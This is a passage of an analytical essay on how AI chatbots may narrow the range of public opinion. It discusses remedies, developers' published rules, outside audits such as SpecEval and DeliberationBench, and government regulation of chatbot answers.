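| Answers with no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |

An effective number of four means the answers are as varied as if four ideas were equally common. The rise from 3.3 could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and nobody rated the quality of the answers. Still, a developer could add such instructions where users don't see them, with little work and no effort from users. An instruction to avoid the obvious answer might work less well if everyone used it, since nearly all the models in Parikh's census that didn't choose ketchup chose mustard.

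Asking for several answers looks more promising. Of the 750 answers to the plain request for one metaphor about time, 132 offered several. The models compared time to 37 things in total, 26 of which appeared only in these lists. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers but 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor. The models can evidently produce many alternatives that they rarely choose when they give just one.

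A list would also let users choose. Suppose a chatbot presents positions at 30, 50 and 70 to the earlier two camps at 20 and 80, with an uptake of one third. If people move towards the position nearest their own, the standard deviation falls from 30 to 26.7. A single shared answer would reduce it to 20, and so would the list if everyone moved towards whichever position came first.

Developers could also change how they train models. Jiang and colleagues concluded that this would be necessary, because a setting meant to produce more varied text had failed to do so, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang's team tested no change to training. In the formula for training on scores, raising the penalty *β* restores variety but also makes worse answers more common. With *β* at 0.05, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than an equally good rival appears 88% of the time, and raising *β* to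 0.5 reduces that to 55%. But an answer that really is better, and scores 0.5 higher, then drops from near certainty to 73%, so users get the worse answer more than a quarter of the time. Parikh found that imitating example answers caused most of the convergence, which suggests training on several good but different examples for each question.

A more ambitious idea is to build models that represent several viewpoints. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and other researchers described three ways to do this. A model could set out the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective the user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in the population would. In the uptake model, the third approach narrows opinion nearly as much as a single shared answer, even though it sounds the fairest, because each user in effect hears from a random member of the public. Adopting each user's own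 perspective would preserve the full spread of opinion, but only by telling users what they already think.

### Reducing uptake

Users can write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot. The benefit is limited, because participants in the standard experiments on advice already do this and still move about a third of the way towards the advice. Writing an answer first probably matters most for people who would otherwise have no opinion and might adopt the chatbot's answer whole.

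The habit is more clearly useful in groups. In the earlier example, the average of four people's guesses was exactly right until they consulted a system. A committee that collected its members' guesses first could still use that average after they consulted the system.

Assistants could also give reasons for their answers so that users can judge them, but this probably would not make users less likely to accept the answers. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports that giving reasons did not stop the advice from influencing people, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive when they gave more information. Warnings that a writing assistant might be biased also made little difference.

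Opposing arguments made people's views less polarised in Hruschka and Appel's study, so an assistant that routinely challenged its users might bring their positions closer together even as it gave them the understanding that Mill wanted. That would count as success for someone who objects only to agreement without reasons, but not for someone who objects to the agreement itself.

### More systems to choose from

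Competition policy can keep any one company from answering most of the world's questions. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify, do more to diversify answers, because a university, church or political party could train one on its own texts.

But competition can preserve the range of opinion only if the competing models influence people differently. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with models from six companies, including two open-weight models, and found no overall difference in how conversations with them changed people's views on any of the twelve topics. An apparent difference on US emissions targets disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests. Participants did notice differences in quality, rating DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 lower on most measures. Only about 40 people discussed each topic with each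 model, so the study could have missed modest differences in influence. But it suggests that companies can compete on qualities users notice while their models change opinions in much the same way.

Even real differences between chatbots would do little to preserve disagreement if people chose among them without regard to their own opinions. Suppose five equally popular chatbots give answers of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. If people choose at random, the standard deviation in the usual example falls to 20.5, barely above the 20 for a single chatbot. If people at 20 all use the chatbot that answers 30, and people at 80 the one that answers 70, it falls only to 26.7. Competition therefore preserves disagreement mainly when people pick chatbots that suit their views, as many do with newspapers, but that sorting also makes each camp more uniform.

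### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company wants Claude to help people reason and weigh evidence well, and not to encourage "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

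By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and not share its own opinion on subjects such as abortion. It can still say that a claim is false. Anthropic accepts some dependence on AI. It compares healthy reliance to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is reasonable as long as the trust depends on how reliable the source is.

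These are aims for Claude to weigh against others. The constitution lists seven things that Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons, and homogenising opinion is not among them. Businesses that build products on Claude can also change its even-handed defaults, within limits.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, which include human agency as well as honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively by default, though users can explicitly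 ask it to take a side. It shouldn't take one just to please them.

That last rule is meant to reduce sycophancy, but in the uptake model a less sycophantic chatbot narrows the range of opinion more. The rule is still a good one, because a chatbot that flatters people leaves their mistakes in place along with their differences. However, a developer that removes flattery will have a greater need for other ways to protect variety.

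*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on agency in which OpenAI says it doesn't want the model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model should raise things the person may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and leave the decision to them. This protects each person's agency, but a model could do this for ten million users and still lead them all to the same conclusion, because each would have reflected carefully on the same considerations.

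In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reports that the October version of the Model Spec left the principles containing this promise unchanged. The promise would rule out one way for a company to push its own politics, but it doesn't cover a slant that the model picks up by accident in training.

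### Whether anyone checks

OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, and in March it gave several reasons. Training can lag behind changes to the rules or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same admission about the October version.

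OpenAI measures how well its models comply with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI says its models have improved over time, though it attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules. Anthropic appears to have a similar evaluation. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of online notes, mentions one called Constitutional Adherence, which covers seven themes including honesty.

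Outsiders have also audited models against their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which its authors call the first systematic audit of this kind, covered 16 models from six companies. Models wrote test prompts for each rule, answered them and judged the answers. Anthropic's models followed the rules best. But for the main scores, each model judged its own answers, so the audit would miss a blind spot that affected both answering and judging. It also predates the current versions of both companies' documents.

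All these tests grade answers one at a time, and homogenisation doesn't show up in a single answer. A chatbot could give every user the same three arguments for a policy and the same three against, and get full marks for balance each time. Checking whether Anthropic keeps its promise about homogenised views would require surveying the people who use Claude.

### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

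*DeliberationBench*, the study in which 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six models, comes closest to such a check. People disagree about which way a chatbot ought to move opinion, so they won't agree on whether its influence is good, but they might agree that some ways of changing people's minds are fair. Hewitt and colleagues therefore chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, as their standard of fairness.

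For each of 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, the study compared the average change of opinion in the poll with the average change after a chat. The two changes tended to go in the same direction, both on national politics (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such match among people who had chatted about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain the result.

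Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing material for a poll, and no choice is completely neutral. The results also go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. A chatbot might do better than a poll by supplying information that the citizens lacked, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not necessarily a fault. They also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

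The main score also uses only averages, so it can miss homogenisation. The team calculated the spread of opinion separately and found that only the polls had narrowed it. A chatbot that matched the polls in every respect would therefore narrow it too. Hewitt and colleagues see the narrowing in the polls as a benefit, which seems reasonable when people have heard each other's reasons. A fall in the standard deviation therefore can't by itself count as failing the test. A better version would also record people's reasons and check whether those reasons had become more alike. Developers could run it on each major new model, since it needs only a few thousand people for about ten minutes each.

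### Governments and the content of answers

Some governments have made rules about the views that chatbots express. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It required the models to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking, which included acknowledging uncertainty. Developers could not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless users asked for them or could readily see them. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology to keep out. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts.

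The order applied only to government purchases, so a company could still sell a different model to the public. But keeping two versions costs money, and a customer as large as the US government could easily influence which model everyone else gets. A later president could also keep the word "neutral" and change the example.

China's rules went much further. Measures that took effect in August 2023 required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incited people to subvert state power. A technical standard issued in February 2024 directed providers to test their models on at least 500 questions that the models should refuse to answer, and to ensure that they refused at least 95% of them. It also limited refusals to 5% on a separate set of questions about subjects such as China's political system and history. To comply, providers therefore needed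 chatbots that discussed these subjects within the official limits rather than avoiding politics altogether.

Rules like these can worsen homogenisation because they apply to every company at once. Rival developers might otherwise make different mistakes or have different biases, but a common rule makes their answers more alike, and adding another competitor no longer helps. This can happen even when the rule is well intended, since a moderate answer narrows opinion as much as propaganda does if every chatbot has to give it.

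Governments can regulate how chatbots influence people without prescribing views. The European Union's AI Act, which Hewitt and colleagues cite, prohibits certain kinds of harmful manipulation, regardless of the opinion being promoted. Governments could also require developers to publish the instructions they give chatbots on political subjects and to give researchers access to usage data. They could fund the experiments on whole towns that only the platforms can currently run.

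### Deciding which questions are settled

Any remedy that makes chatbots' answers more varied needs a way to distinguish questions where variety is valuable from those where it is dangerous. Giving everyone the same view on how to vote would homogenise their opinions, but giving a range of views on how much paracetamol to take would harm people.

An assistant can misjudge whether a question is settled. Presenting two sides on whether vaccines cause autism, for example, gives a bad idea an undeserved hearing. But an assistant that treats an open question as settled can stop people from looking for the truth. In the 1960s, one that followed medical opinion would have told everyone that bacteria don't cause stomach ulcers.

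Many questions involve both facts and values. Whether to build more nuclear power stations depends partly on how many people each source of energy kills, and partly on how much weight to give to distant generations. A sensible assistant would give everyone the same figures and then set out several ways to weigh them. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because somebody still has to choose which figures to include. The GPT-4o history summaries that moved readers slightly to the left were all factually accurate.

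It also helps if chatbots express degrees of certainty. A chatbot that calls a claim 95% likely and names the best evidence against it gives users an answer they can use, and gives researchers who doubt the claim somewhere to start. Even if that confidence is justified, about one in twenty such claims will be false. If the chatbot presents them all as true, its users will share the same errors and have no hint of where to look for them.

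Developers currently make most of the decisions about how models handle contested questions. OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. But a commitment to objectivity also requires judging which claims are facts. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to base its confidence on the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. That might have helped when many doctors doubted that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but it also lets a company's model contradict experts when answering millions of people.

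The public could have more say in how chatbots answer. One of the polls behind *DeliberationBench* was a forum that Meta held in 2023, where 393 Americans discussed which perspectives and sources chatbots should use, and how much answers should vary between users. Such a panel has a better claim than a company to speak for the public on questions of value, but it is not especially qualified to judge whether a medical question is settled. And if every developer adopted the same panel's list of settled questions, any mistake in it would affect all their users. It seems safer for each developer to decide independently which questions to treat as settled, and to publish those decisions, so that a question one chatbot wrongly treats as settled may still be open on another.
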